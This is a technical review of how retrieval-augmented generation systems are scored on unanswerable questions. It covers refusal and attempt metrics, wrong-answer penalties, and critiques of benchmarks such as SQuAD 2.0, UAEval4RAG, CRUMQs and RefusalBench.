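Newer studies still combine different kinds of questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) deliberately combines five datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 (whose passages lack the answer), a version of MuSiQue with one supporting document removed, and a dataset of unsolved problems and future events. *AbstentionBench* (2025) groups its questions by scenario and separates those with no agreed answer from those that more context would make answerable. Separate scores are more useful to a developer, who can fill a gap in the corpus but can't resolve an unsolved problem.

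### Answers from the model's own memory

A language model may have learned an answer in training that the corpus lacks. A model trained on web pages from late 2025 could give the figure for copper horse armor without any passage. Thakur and colleagues allow such answers, so they treat a question as unanswerable only if the corpus lacks the answer and the model can't supply it from training. To check this, they compared the models' training cut-off dates with the date of the corpus and asked the models the unanswerable questions without a search.

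Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, apply the opposite rule. If the documents lack the answer to a question, they score any answer as wrong, even if it is true. In August 2026 they tested three commercial RAG products, including one sold by their own company, CustomGPT.ai. They uploaded 1,000 documents to each product and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. The documents turned out to lack the answers to 18 questions. Google's product, running on Gemini 3 Flash, answered these in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct.

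Either rule can be reasonable. A company whose assistant explains its refund policy doesn't want a plausible answer based on other companies' policies, and a model that invents one is using its memory just as it does when it recalls a true fact. But someone who asks for a public fact is worse off if the system withholds a correct answer. The model's instructions should match the rule, since a model shouldn't be penalized for using its memory when its instructions allow it.

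### Counting refusals

Suppose a system gets *C* answerable questions correct, gets *W* wrong and declines *D*. It refuses *R* unanswerable questions and answers the other *A*. Two rates describe its willingness to answer:

correct refusal rate = *R* / (*R* + *A*)

attempt rate = (*C* + *W*) / (*C* + *W* + *D*)

A program that refuses every question has a perfect correct refusal rate and an attempt rate of zero, so a tester needs both rates. The tester also needs accuracy on answerable questions, *C* / (*C* + *W* + *D*), because the attempt rate doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

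The names vary between papers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the correct refusal rate the "abstention rate" and notes that *AbstentionBench* calls it "abstention recall". It also reports an "over-abstention rate", which equals 1 minus the attempt rate. But *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention recall as *R* / (*R* + *A* + *W*). This denominator also includes wrong answers to answerable questions, as cases where the model would have done better to refuse. If a system refuses 70 of 100 unanswerable questions and gets 40 answerable ones wrong, its abstention recall is 0.70 by the first definition and 0.50 by the second.

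A refusal isn't always the only good response. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, therefore define

acceptable ratio = acceptable responses to unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

An LLM judge decides what is acceptable, using different criteria for each type of question. If the user left out an essential detail, for example, a clarifying question is as acceptable as a refusal. They combine this ratio with accuracy on answerable questions:

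joint score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

They recommend that users choose their own weights, and the choice can decide which system wins.

### Two systems on a changing mix of questions

Take two invented systems. System A answers 90 percent of answerable questions correctly and rightly refuses 10 percent of unanswerable ones. System B scores 82 and 70 percent. If a share *u* of the questions is unanswerable, the share that each system handles correctly is

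A: 0.90(1 − *u*) + 0.10*u* = 0.90 − 0.80*u*

B: 0.82(1 − *u*) + 0.70*u* = 0.82 − 0.12*u*

The two are equal when 0.08 = 0.68*u*, which gives *u* = 0.118.

| Unanswerable share of questions | A handles correctly | B handles correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 86.0% | 81.4% |
| 12% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 78.4% |
| 49% | 50.8% | 76.1% |

A beats B by eight points on a clean benchmark, but B does better once more than about 12 percent of the questions are unanswerable. The share of unanswerable questions exceeded that threshold in both years of the University of British Columbia course, and it may have been as high as 49 percent in Warsaw.

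If the judge accepts only correct refusals, the two systems' joint scores are the same as their scores in the 30 percent row, 0.66 and 0.784. A weight of 0.3 therefore has the same effect as assuming that 30 percent of questions will be unanswerable. With a weight of 0.1, A would score higher, 0.82 to 0.808.

### A penalty for wrong answers

These calculations treat a wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad, but Yang and colleagues' CRAG benchmark treats a wrong answer as worse. It gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one. Automatic grading combines the first two categories and gives 1 point for either. The truthfulness score is the average over all questions.

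Suppose a system's answer has probability *p* of being right. Under the automatic version of the rule, the expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, answering has a better expected score than refusing only when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above 0.5. If wrong answers score 0 instead, the expected score for answering is *p*, so even a wild guess is better than refusing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of ten widely used AI benchmarks grade this way, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

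If a wrong answer loses *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). Do Rosario and colleagues set *k* at 4, so answering has a positive expected score only above 80 percent confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes choosing a confidence threshold *t* first and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and 0.75 gives 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). The paper also recommends stating the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, the score partly reflects how well a product's default caution matches the tester's penalty.

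Under CRAG's rule, the cautious system B outscores A at a much lower share of unanswerable questions. Suppose A gets its remaining 10 percent of answerable questions wrong, while B gets 6 percent wrong and declines 12 percent. A then averages 0.80 on answerable questions and −0.90 on unanswerable ones, while B averages 0.76 and −0.30. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, the two systems tie when 0.04(1 − *u*) = 0.60*u*, so B overtakes A when about 6 percent of questions are unanswerable.

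The penalty for wrong answers made a large difference to the scores of the commercial systems that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024. ChatGPT Plus gave perfect or acceptable answers to 73 percent of the questions, and Meta SG, from the company that led the study, to 62 percent. Their truthfulness scores were almost identical, at 41.5 and 41.4 percent, because ChatGPT Plus gave wrong answers to 25 percent and Meta SG to 16 percent. In a separate test, giving GPT-4 Turbo up to five web pages raised its accuracy from 33.5 to 35.9 percent but lowered its truthfulness score from 20.0 to 7.7 percent. The score fell because wrong answers more than doubled, from 13.5 to 28.2 percent.

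CRAG gives zero to "I don't know", to a clarifying question and to an empty response caused by a crash. A justified refusal therefore scores no higher than an unnecessary one, and a program that refuses every question outscores any system that is wrong more often than it is right.

A harsh penalty also makes disputes about what counts as wrong matter more. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product scored 0.862 and Google's scored 0.793. If they had given credit for true answers from memory, the scores would have been about 0.872 and 0.848. Roughly two thirds of OpenAI's lead therefore comes from counting such answers as errors on 18 questions.

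### Denying the premise, or refusing for the wrong reason

When Thakur and colleagues asked about copper horse armor, Gemma 4 31B replied that its passages listed only the other four materials. Qwen3 32B claimed that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game", gave a value of 0, and offered the figure for golden armor. Qwen's reply is premise denial, which Thakur and colleagues don't count as a correct refusal. An old set of documents can show that an item is undocumented, but the item may exist by the time the user asks.

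Other graders treat the same response differently. Wen and colleagues' survey counts refuting the question as a way for a model to abstain. The grading instructions in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) have a separate label for responses that reject the premise and provide no answer. A grader also can't mark every denial as wrong, because telling the user that the Taylor Swift album doesn't exist is correct. The grader has to know what evidence the system had. In *DeclineCraft*, a looser rule that accepts denials as refusals changes some conclusions about newer models and models that reason before answering.

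In that study, Thakur and colleagues also count a response as an attempt when the model denies the existence of something the corpus documents. Such a model appears more willing to answer than one that admits it doesn't know, and the mistake shows up only in the accuracy score.

A model can also be right to refuse a question but wrong about why it can't be answered. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their passages to introduce six kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing facts and false premises. The model had to answer or give a code for the flaw, and a refusal counted as correct only if the code matched. On questions adapted from Natural Questions, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3 percent of the questions it should have refused, but its accuracy in naming the flaw was 54.1 percent. It also refused more than 60 percent of the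 answerable questions, so its low rate of missed refusals was due in large part to how often it refused overall.

The reason for a refusal matters to users, who should rephrase an ambiguous question but check the documents if they contradict each other. Still, requiring the model to give exactly the expected reason can be too strict. One example in *RefusalBench* is a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division". A model that reports finding no information about such a division has picked the code for missing facts instead of the one for false premises, but its response isn't misleading.

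### Refusing, then answering anyway

Some responses combine a refusal with an answer, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Wen and colleagues, whose survey gives this example, call this partial abstention and suggest giving it a weighted score. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* counts it as an answer, however heavily the model hedges.

Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (November 2026) put such responses in a separate category in *MARO*. MARO is a RAG system in which five language-model agents plan the search, retrieve passages, choose between drafts, write the answer and check it. Khoeurn and colleagues compared it with a plain system that searches once and writes one answer. Both systems used Qwen3-14B to answer 100 questions about 245 Korean policy reports. The reports did not contain the answers to 10 of the questions.

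One of those 10 is a question about the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service. MARO responded that the material didn't state the figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies in 2019 and 2020. Khoeurn and colleagues call this a hedge, a response that acknowledges the missing information but offers related information in its place. The counts in the table are totals from three runs on the same questions.

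| Questions | System | Refused | Hedged | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (10 × 3) | MARO | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Unanswerable (10 × 3) | Plain RAG | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Answerable (90 × 3) | MARO | 0 | 2 | 268 |
| Answerable (90 × 3) | Plain RAG | 55 | 0 | 215 |

MARO's correct refusal rate is 80 percent if hedges count as refusals and zero if they count as answers. Under the first rule, it also almost never declines an answerable question, so it looks close to ideal. Scoring hedges as a separate category shows that MARO supplies unrequested figures, while the plain system declines a fifth of the questions it could have answered from the reports.

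These habits also affected the comparison of answer quality. An LLM judge scored correctness from 0 to 2 and could give full marks for a clean refusal of an unanswerable question. On the 90 answerable questions, MARO led the plain system by 0.141. Including the 10 unanswerable questions reduced the lead to 0.060, too small to distinguish from chance. Two simplified versions of MARO led the plain system by 0.100 and 0.093 on the answerable questions but trailed it by 0.037 and 0.010 over all 100. None of those four differences was statistically reliable either, so the simplified versions had no proven advantage on either set.

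Khoeurn and colleagues found that the plain system had retrieved at least one gold passage in 25 of its 55 false refusals, and they blame the strict instruction to answer only from the passages. But it had retrieved all the gold passages in only 3 cases. Many of the questions need facts from several passages, so the language model may often have been right to decline, even though the corpus contained the answer. Improving the search might therefore reduce false refusals more than loosening the prompt would.

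A fixed rule classified the responses. A response containing the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" counted as a refusal if it was under 400 characters and as a hedge otherwise. Any response with certain other admissions that information was missing also counted as a hedge. The rule is crude because a long but clean refusal would count as a hedge, and no human checked the line between hedges and answers. Still, on whether a response was a proper refusal, the rule matched human reviewers' judgments in 67 of 80 ratings, compared with only 45 for the LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B.

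## How well do systems refuse unanswerable questions written to test them?

The Korean test had only 10 unanswerable questions, too few for a reliable comparison. Testers who want hundreds have to write them or have a language model write them, and the method strongly affects the results. When the corpus lacked the answer, GPT-4o responded acceptably to more than 80 percent of questions in a 2024 test but only about a quarter in a 2025 test.

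### Near misses in SQuAD 2.0

The first large test of this kind was SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018. They added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD. Crowd workers wrote each one while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, which had to contain something that looked like an answer. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, a system can wrongly answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". One model's score for word overlap with the reference answers was 86 on the original SQuAD and 66 on the new version.

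This method leaves patterns that a model can learn. A worker can make a question unanswerable by adding "never", replacing a word with its opposite or swapping one name for another. After training on thousands of such questions, a model may refuse whenever it detects one of these changes, without checking whether the paragraph has the answer. It would then do well on more questions by the same workers and badly on a plain question about a missing document. Muhamed and colleagues make a similar complaint about fixed tests in general, and add that models can memorise the questions.

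SQuAD 2.0 also involves no search, because it supplies a paragraph with each question. Later tests posed unanswerable questions to RAG systems. Khoeurn and colleagues credit the RGB benchmark with introducing a test of whether a system declines to answer when the retrieved documents lack the answer. But a company testing its own assistant needs questions about its own documents.

### Six kinds of request for any corpus

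UAEval4RAG, the framework by Peng and colleagues, uses a language model to write unanswerable requests for any corpus the tester supplies. For five of its six kinds of request, the framework picks a random passage, then the model writes a request of that kind and explains why it fits. A second prompt checks the result.

Questions about missing information need another method, because a model given only the corpus can't identify what the corpus lacks. The program takes key phrases from the documents, searches for recent news articles about them and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It then finds the six passages in the corpus closest to the question and has a model answer from them. If that answer doesn't match the article's, the program adds the question to the test.

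The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses from three 2024 models, with TriviaQA documents as the corpus. There are 100 requests of each kind.

| Kind of request | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential detail missing | "Is a pet allowed?" | 17 | 30 | 34 |
| False premise | when the first Disney resort in Georgia opened | 81 | 94 | 74 |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46 | 79 | 51 |
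| Unsupported format | asking a text-only system for a photo | 32 | 88 | 16 |
| Unsafe | how to disable the seat-belt chime in other people's cars | 58 | 76 | 54 |
| Answer not in the corpus | a question written from recent news | 81 | 95 | 77 |
| Average | | 52.5 | 77.0 | 51.0 |

The average score is a poor measure of how a system handles missing evidence, partly because it includes unsafe requests, and declining those is a different skill from noticing that the documents lack an answer. Questions whose answers were not in the corpus were among the easiest, with 77 to 97 percent acceptable responses across TriviaQA and MuSiQue. Claude's average is 24.5 points above GPT-4o's, but more than a third of that lead comes from requests for unsupported formats. The results for each category would be more useful to a developer whose users never ask for photos.

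The grading may explain some of the low scores. The written criteria accept a plain refusal when a request lacks an essential detail, but an example in the LLM judge's instructions marks "I don't know" as unacceptable when the question is who was Prime Minister in 1956, because the system should have asked for clarification. Three candidate judges matched the researchers' labels on 81 to 84 percent of responses, so differences of a few points between systems mean little.

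Some requests also have questionable labels. One of the sample "nonsensical" requests asks how long it would take all 22 million residents of Beijing to walk to Shanghai. The model that generated it also generated an explanation that nobody could walk that far in one day, but the question sets no time limit. A system could reasonably estimate the time in weeks, and the judge might then mark it down for not refusing. The researchers judged that 92 percent of the requests they checked fitted their assigned categories.

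The six-passage search is a weak check that questions written from the news are unanswerable. If the answer is elsewhere in the corpus, or the checking model misses it, the test includes an answerable question labelled unanswerable.

Peng and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of search components with GPT-4o on TriviaQA and MuSiQue. They conclude that no combination was best everywhere, because the three with the highest joint scores on TriviaQA were all different from the top three on MuSiQue. But the top three on TriviaQA were only 0.2 points apart. A combination of Cohere's embedding model, Cohere's re-ranker and HyDE came second on MuSiQue and was within 1.2 points of the best on TriviaQA, so a developer could use it for both with little loss in score.

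Re-ranking with GPT-4o had a clearer effect. With OpenAI's embeddings on TriviaQA, it raised the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 49.0 to 54.3 percent, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 88.4 to 77.6 percent. The system attempted fewer answerable questions after re-ranking, perhaps because the re-ranker discarded useful passages.

### How much the instructions matter

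Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than changing the search. Peng and colleagues compared a default prompt with two that told the model when to refuse. The detailed prompt gave an instruction for each kind of request tested, such as to ask for missing details, point out false assumptions, or decline formats other than text. The strict prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and reject everything else. The table gives results for GPT-4o, which the paper sometimes calls GPT-4, with one search configuration per corpus.

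| Corpus | Prompt | Answerable questions attempted | Answerable questions correct | Acceptable responses to unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Default | 99.2% | 88.4% | 49.0% |
| TriviaQA | Detailed | 97.2% | 87.2% | 84.7% |
| TriviaQA | Strict | 81.2% | 74.8% | 82.3% |
| MuSiQue | Default | 76.2% | 52.2% | 55.7% |
| MuSiQue | Detailed | 51.8% | 38.2% | 90.2% |
| MuSiQue | Strict | 24.8% | 18.0% | 87.8% |

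The paper's detailed results don't fully support its introduction, which says the best prompt brings a gain of about 80 percent with minimal effect on answerable questions. The largest gain is 35.7 points, or 73 percent of the original score, and the detailed prompt lowered accuracy on MuSiQue by 14 points. Whether the detailed prompt is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. It gives a net benefit once these make up about 3 percent of requests on TriviaQA and about 29 percent on MuSiQue.

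On MuSiQue, the strict prompt cut the share of answerable questions the model attempted from 76.2 to 24.8 percent, but the share of attempted answers that were correct rose only from about 69 to 73 percent. The model was therefore almost as likely to decline a question it would have got right as one it would have got wrong.

A low score under the default prompt is therefore partly due to not telling the model what to do. GPT-4o could recognise most of these requests when its instructions described them. The detailed prompt may still overstate how well the system performs, because it lists the same categories the test uses, and users will also send requests that fit none of them. Instructions can also fail when the retrieved text is misleading, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models.

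### Questions that join the corpus to something outside it

The news questions may have been easy to refuse partly because each asked for a single fact. If nothing in the retrieved passages resembles that fact, the model has little to build a wrong answer from. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made harder questions, called CRUMQs, by combining several facts, some of which the corpus may contain.

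In an invented example, a corpus reports that a company bought a factory in 2021, and a recent article outside the corpus gives the size of the factory's workforce. The question is how many people work at the factory that the company bought in 2021. A search of the corpus finds the purchase, and perhaps the size of another factory's workforce, but not the answer.

To produce such questions automatically, Liu and colleagues extracted topics from a corpus and its users' requests. For each topic, they collected up to 200 related articles from news sites, preprint servers and the medical database PubMed. They split the corpus and the articles into passages and formed groups of two to six, each with at least one passage from outside the corpus. A language model then wrote questions that needed information from more than one passage. The whole question was unanswerable from the corpus if every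 passage came from outside it; otherwise, the corpus contained part of the information needed.

The program then searched the corpus for the ten passages closest to each question, and a language model checked that the passages didn't answer it. Further checks removed questions that took the wrong number of steps, had unclear answers or didn't need their passages. Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and checked the questions. The process produced 3,048 questions from two large document collections.

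Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could take shortcuts instead of connecting facts. They gave four models all the evidence for each question and measured F1, then repeated the test with the supporting passages separated so that a model could not connect them. Dividing the second score by the first gives the share of performance that doesn't depend on connecting facts. This share reached 96.7 percent for answers on MultiHop-RAG, an older benchmark of news questions, and was at most 23.6 percent on the new questions. These figures are ratios of scores, not percentages of questions as the paper describes them. For example, a model that scores 80 on the first test and 76 on the second has a ratio of 95 percent, regardless of how many questions it answers correctly.

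When models had all the evidence, the best answer score was also much lower on the new questions (31.9) than on MultiHop-RAG (84.4). Some of the gap may reflect real difficulty, but long reference answers or mistakes by the model that wrote them would also lower the score. Liu and colleagues reviewed some of the questions by hand but give no error rate.

For comparison, they used Peng and colleagues' method to write news questions for the same two collections. The table shows the share of responses that were acceptable, the share that asked for clarification, and the share of answers that matched the reference.

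| Model | Questions | Acceptable | Asked for clarification | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single fact from news | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CRUMQs | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | Single fact from news | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | CRUMQs | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | Single fact from news | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | CRUMQs | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

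Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models gave far fewer acceptable responses to CRUMQs. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o fit that conclusion, but GPT-5's share of acceptable responses appears to be 0.28 on both question sets. The GPT-5 and GPT-4o rows may have been swapped in one half of the table. As printed, GPT-4o's responses often requested clarification on one set and almost never on the other, while GPT-5's did the reverse. Swapping the two labels in one half would make each model's pattern consistent across the sets, and GPT-5's share would then fall from 0.67 to 0.28. Until someone confirms the labels, the GPT-5 result is weak evidence in either direction. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o gave a smaller share of acceptable responses on CRUMQs with all four search configurations tested.

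The last column shows that the models gave the reference answer to between a quarter and two fifths of the single-fact questions, although the corpus supposedly lacked it. Some recent articles may have repeated old facts that the models learned in training, and the search for nearby passages may have missed documents that had the answer. Some questions may also be easy to guess. The share of matching answers was lower for CRUMQs, but still 12 to 19 percent.

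Scores from generated questions also vary greatly with the corpus. GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81 to 85 percent of news questions in Peng and colleagues' experiments on Wikipedia documents, but to 67 percent or fewer in those by Liu and colleagues. Both used the same method, though Liu and colleagues generated the questions with a different model. A larger corpus also probably returns more passages close to the topic, which would make a system more likely to answer. Developers therefore can't use a published refusal rate to predict the rate on another set of documents.

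### Damaging questions that models could answer

RefusalBench, by Muhamed and colleagues, takes answerable questions and alters either the question or its passages. For example, it might add a second, contradictory revenue figure to a passage or remove the name that the question asks for. Each alteration has one of three strengths, and a competent model should still answer after the lightest but refuse after the two stronger ones.

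Muhamed and colleagues compiled 176 instructions for introducing flaws. Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro applied them, and an altered question could enter the test only if all four models approved it. Requiring agreement was sensible because, in the single-document version, the models approved an average of 91 percent of their own alterations but 82 percent of each other's. An expert then checked 180 alterations from each version and passed 93.1 percent of the single-document ones and 88.3 percent of the multi-document ones.

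The single-document version has 1,600 items made from 100 Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia passage. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly refused 73.0 percent of the items that called for refusal. The multi-document version has 1,506 items made from 100 questions in business, finance, health, law and science, each with ten passages, up to five of them relevant. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of correct refusals on that version, at 47.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell to 36.1 percent.

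More passages probably make refusal harder, since a flaw may affect one passage while the others look normal. But the two versions also differ in the source of the questions, the length of the answers and the mix of flaws. The 73.0 and 47.4 percent figures come from different models. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the fall was from 62.3 to 47.4 percent.

### What the selection does to the gap

Every tested frontier model had correctly answered all 100 original questions in the single-document version. For the other version, the researchers chose questions on which leading models had earned perfect scores. This helps isolate the effect of the flaw, because a model that gets only the altered version wrong did not find the original question too hard.

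Testing a model only on questions it has already answered correctly fixes its starting score at 100 percent, which makes the gap between that score and its refusal rate look larger than it would with ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers 85 percent of randomly chosen questions correctly and properly refuses 73 percent of the flawed ones, a gap of 12 points. If a tester keeps only the questions the model answered correctly, the gap becomes 27 points, even if the refusal rate stays the same. Some of the loss may also be chance, because a model that answers a question correctly once won't always do so again.

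The selection probably makes refusal harder too. Natural Questions has been public since 2019, and if every leading model answers a question correctly, they often learned the answer in training. A model can then still give that answer when the altered passage no longer contains it. It is fair to count this as a missed refusal, because the instructions forbid using outside knowledge. But models would be less likely to make this mistake with a company's private documents, whose contents they have never seen.

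Requiring all four models to approve each alteration may instead make the test easier. It removes flaws that any one of them failed to recognise even when told what to look for, and these could be the most difficult ones. How far the two effects cancel out is unknown, so the 73.0 percent is better read as Claude 4 Sonnet's score on this test than as the share of unanswerable questions it would refuse in use.

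### When the reason has to match

Much of the shortfall on RefusalBench comes from refusals that gave the wrong reason. GPT-4o declined 95.7 percent of the single-document items that it should have refused, but named the expected flaw in only 54.1 percent of those refusals, so it scored about 52 percent. The Claude models answered about 11 percent of the items that they should have refused, so Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 73.0 percent, lost roughly 11 points for answering and 16 points for giving the wrong reason. If any refusal counted as correct, GPT-4o would score higher than Claude 4 Sonnet instead of about 20 points lower.

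Some of these errors are debatable because the categories overlap, as with the question about a non-existent Mars division. For such cases, the instructions give an order of priority, with false premises first and missing information last.

The hardest category was a mismatch in the level of detail, as when a question asks for the average salary at a company and the passages give the pay of only two of its fifty employees. On the single-document version, no model chose the code for this mismatch in more than 31.1 percent of cases. Models often reported missing information instead, which also describes the problem fairly and would hardly mislead a user. They identified 76 to 98 percent of the cases in which a needed fact was absent. Those cases are closer to what happens when a corpus lacks a document, so the overall score may understate how well these models handle that situation.

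### The price of caution

Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions tended to wrongly refuse more answerable ones. On the single-document version, GPT-4o wrongly refused 62.8 percent of the lightly altered items that it should have answered, and the Claude models wrongly refused 32 to 42 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly refused only 17.8 percent, but answered 21.5 percent of the items it should have refused.

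If every refusal of a flawed question and every attempt at an answerable one counts as correct, the more cautious GPT-4o outscores o4-mini only when more than about 72 percent of questions are flawed. No service described so far had a share that high, counting only questions without an answer. Counting attempts as correct is reasonable here because wrong or poor answers made up less than 3 percent of all responses.

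These false refusal rates are probably higher than they would be with ordinary questions. The answerable items all contain some deliberate uncertainty, even if a careful reader could resolve it. The prompt also describes six reasons for refusing, with an example of each, and adds a seventh code for any other problem. This list may make models refuse more often than they would under normal instructions. The default prompt in Peng and colleagues' test seems to have had the opposite effect, making models look too willing to answer.

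Asking the models how confident they were would not have solved the problem. They reported the highest confidence level in 73 to 99 percent of responses, depending on the model. Of those responses, 68.5 percent were right for Claude 4 Sonnet and 40.6 percent for GPT-4.1.

Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet more reasoning before it replied improved its refusals by at most 0.9 points, and its accuracy on answerable items fell from 57.7 to 56.1 percent. Larger models weren't consistently better either. Qwen 1.5's accuracy on answerable items rose from 13.0 percent with 4 billion parameters to 56.1 percent with 7 billion, but its refusal score stayed below 17 percent at every size.

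Muhamed and colleagues see more promise in training. In the OLMo 2 family, models trained on pairs of better and worse responses refused more accurately than models trained only to imitate good responses. The largest improvement was more than threefold, but the best of these scores was only 19.3 percent. On the *Minecraft* test, Thakur and colleagues found that training models to refuse made them refuse more unanswerable questions but also attempt fewer answerable ones. After this training, the accuracy of one model with 3 billion parameters on answerable questions fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent.

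The newest models evaluated on these three generated tests are from 2025 and include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Later models may well refuse more accurately, particularly when the instructions describe what to look for. However, *HopRefusalBench* (2026), which tests systems that search in several steps, suggests that the problem persists, since even the model with the highest rate of correct stops failed mainly by making up answers.

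## How can a tester tell that the retrieved passages lacked the answer?

Researchers who delete the answer from a passage know that a model given only that passage should refuse to answer. When a system runs its own search, nobody knows in advance what the passages will contain. Refusing the same question can be right with one retriever's results and wrong with another's, so a tester can grade a refusal only after checking whether the passages contained the answer.

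A benchmark's relevance judgments can wrongly indicate that the retrieved passages lacked the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars, such as sucrose. The search returns a document explaining that the test relies on an enzyme, glucose oxidase, that is very specific to glucose. A model given this document should answer. But the judgments list the document as irrelevant, and the search misses the gold document, which contains the same text. A tester who relied on the judgments would reward a refusal and mark a correct answer wrong.

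The easiest way is to use the judgments that come free with the benchmark and apply a no-gold label, which marks a set of retrieved passages as lacking the answer if it contains no gold document. The alternative is a content label, which a person or an LLM judge assigns after reading the passages. Content labels take far more work because each retriever returns a different set for each question. With four retrievers and 858 questions, there are 3,432 sets to read.

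### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition for labeling passages by their content. Retrieved passages are sufficient for a question if some answer to it is plausible given the information in them. One of the paper's example questions is in which year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passages identify the publisher as the British Railways Board and state that the Board operated from 1963 to 2001. Both facts are needed, and together they are sufficient.

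A passage that says "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

A plausible answer can be false, so passages that gave the wrong year for the Board's closure would still be sufficient, though a model that repeated the error would be marked wrong for accuracy. Because this definition doesn't require a reference answer, a developer can also apply it to live questions.

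Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, with one worked example in its instructions. Its labels matched human labels for 93 percent of 115 questions with their passages, so it made about eight errors. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the passages gave the right label 81 percent of the time.

They then used this rater to study answers from mid-2024 models. The rater labeled the context insufficient for 55.4 percent of 500 MuSiQue questions. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, and on multi-step questions wrong answers outnumbered refusals. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models had learned most of these answers in training. Some questions were easy to guess, such as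 which of two bands has more members. For others, the passages supplied one missing fact and the model knew the rest.

The MuSiQue figure of 55.4 percent is surprisingly high, given that the dataset includes paragraphs covering every step of each of these questions. The rater's accuracy on MuSiQue's long chains of facts is unknown, because the 115 test items came from four other datasets. If the rater missed some of the links, 55.4 percent is too high, and some of the correct answers labeled "without sufficient context" did have sufficient context.

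The results on the 115 human-labelled items fit that suspicion. On the 52 that people judged to have insufficient context, five models refused 50 to 73 percent of the time and answered correctly only 8 to 23 percent of the time. But Joren and colleagues had chosen these questions to depend on the passages, so the models were also less likely to answer correctly by guessing or from memory.

### Good passages that nobody marked

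The no-gold label depends on relevance judgments, which have large gaps. In MS MARCO, 94 percent of the 6,980 development questions have only one passage marked relevant, out of 8.8 million in the collection. In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) ran a search system on these questions, and it ranked an unmarked passage first for 5,112 of them. Crowd workers who compared that passage with the marked one preferred the unmarked passage for 2,996 of those 5,112 questions, or 59 percent.

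Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, tried to fill such gaps for 3,657 questions from seven test sets, including MS MARCO and Natural Questions. They collected the top ten passages from each of 25 search systems and filtered out the obviously irrelevant ones. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B then debated each remaining passage, one starting from the position that it was relevant and the other from the opposite position. Crowd workers decided the 3.5 percent of cases in which the two copies still disagreed after two rounds. This process found 29,824 relevant passages that the original annotators had not marked, in addition to the 6,976 they had marked. Adding the new passages changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems.

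Their figures also allow a rough check of the no-gold label. Contriever, a weak retriever in this test, originally found a marked passage in its first ten results for 31 percent of questions. With the added marks, that rose to 50 percent, so about 28 percent of the searches that had seemed to fail (19 out of 69) had found a relevant passage. For Arctic, a newer and much stronger retriever, the score rose from 76 to 87 percent, so the share was 11 out of 24, or about 46 percent. The share tends to be higher for stronger retrievers, but BM25 comes out at 40 percent despite being weaker than several systems with lower shares.

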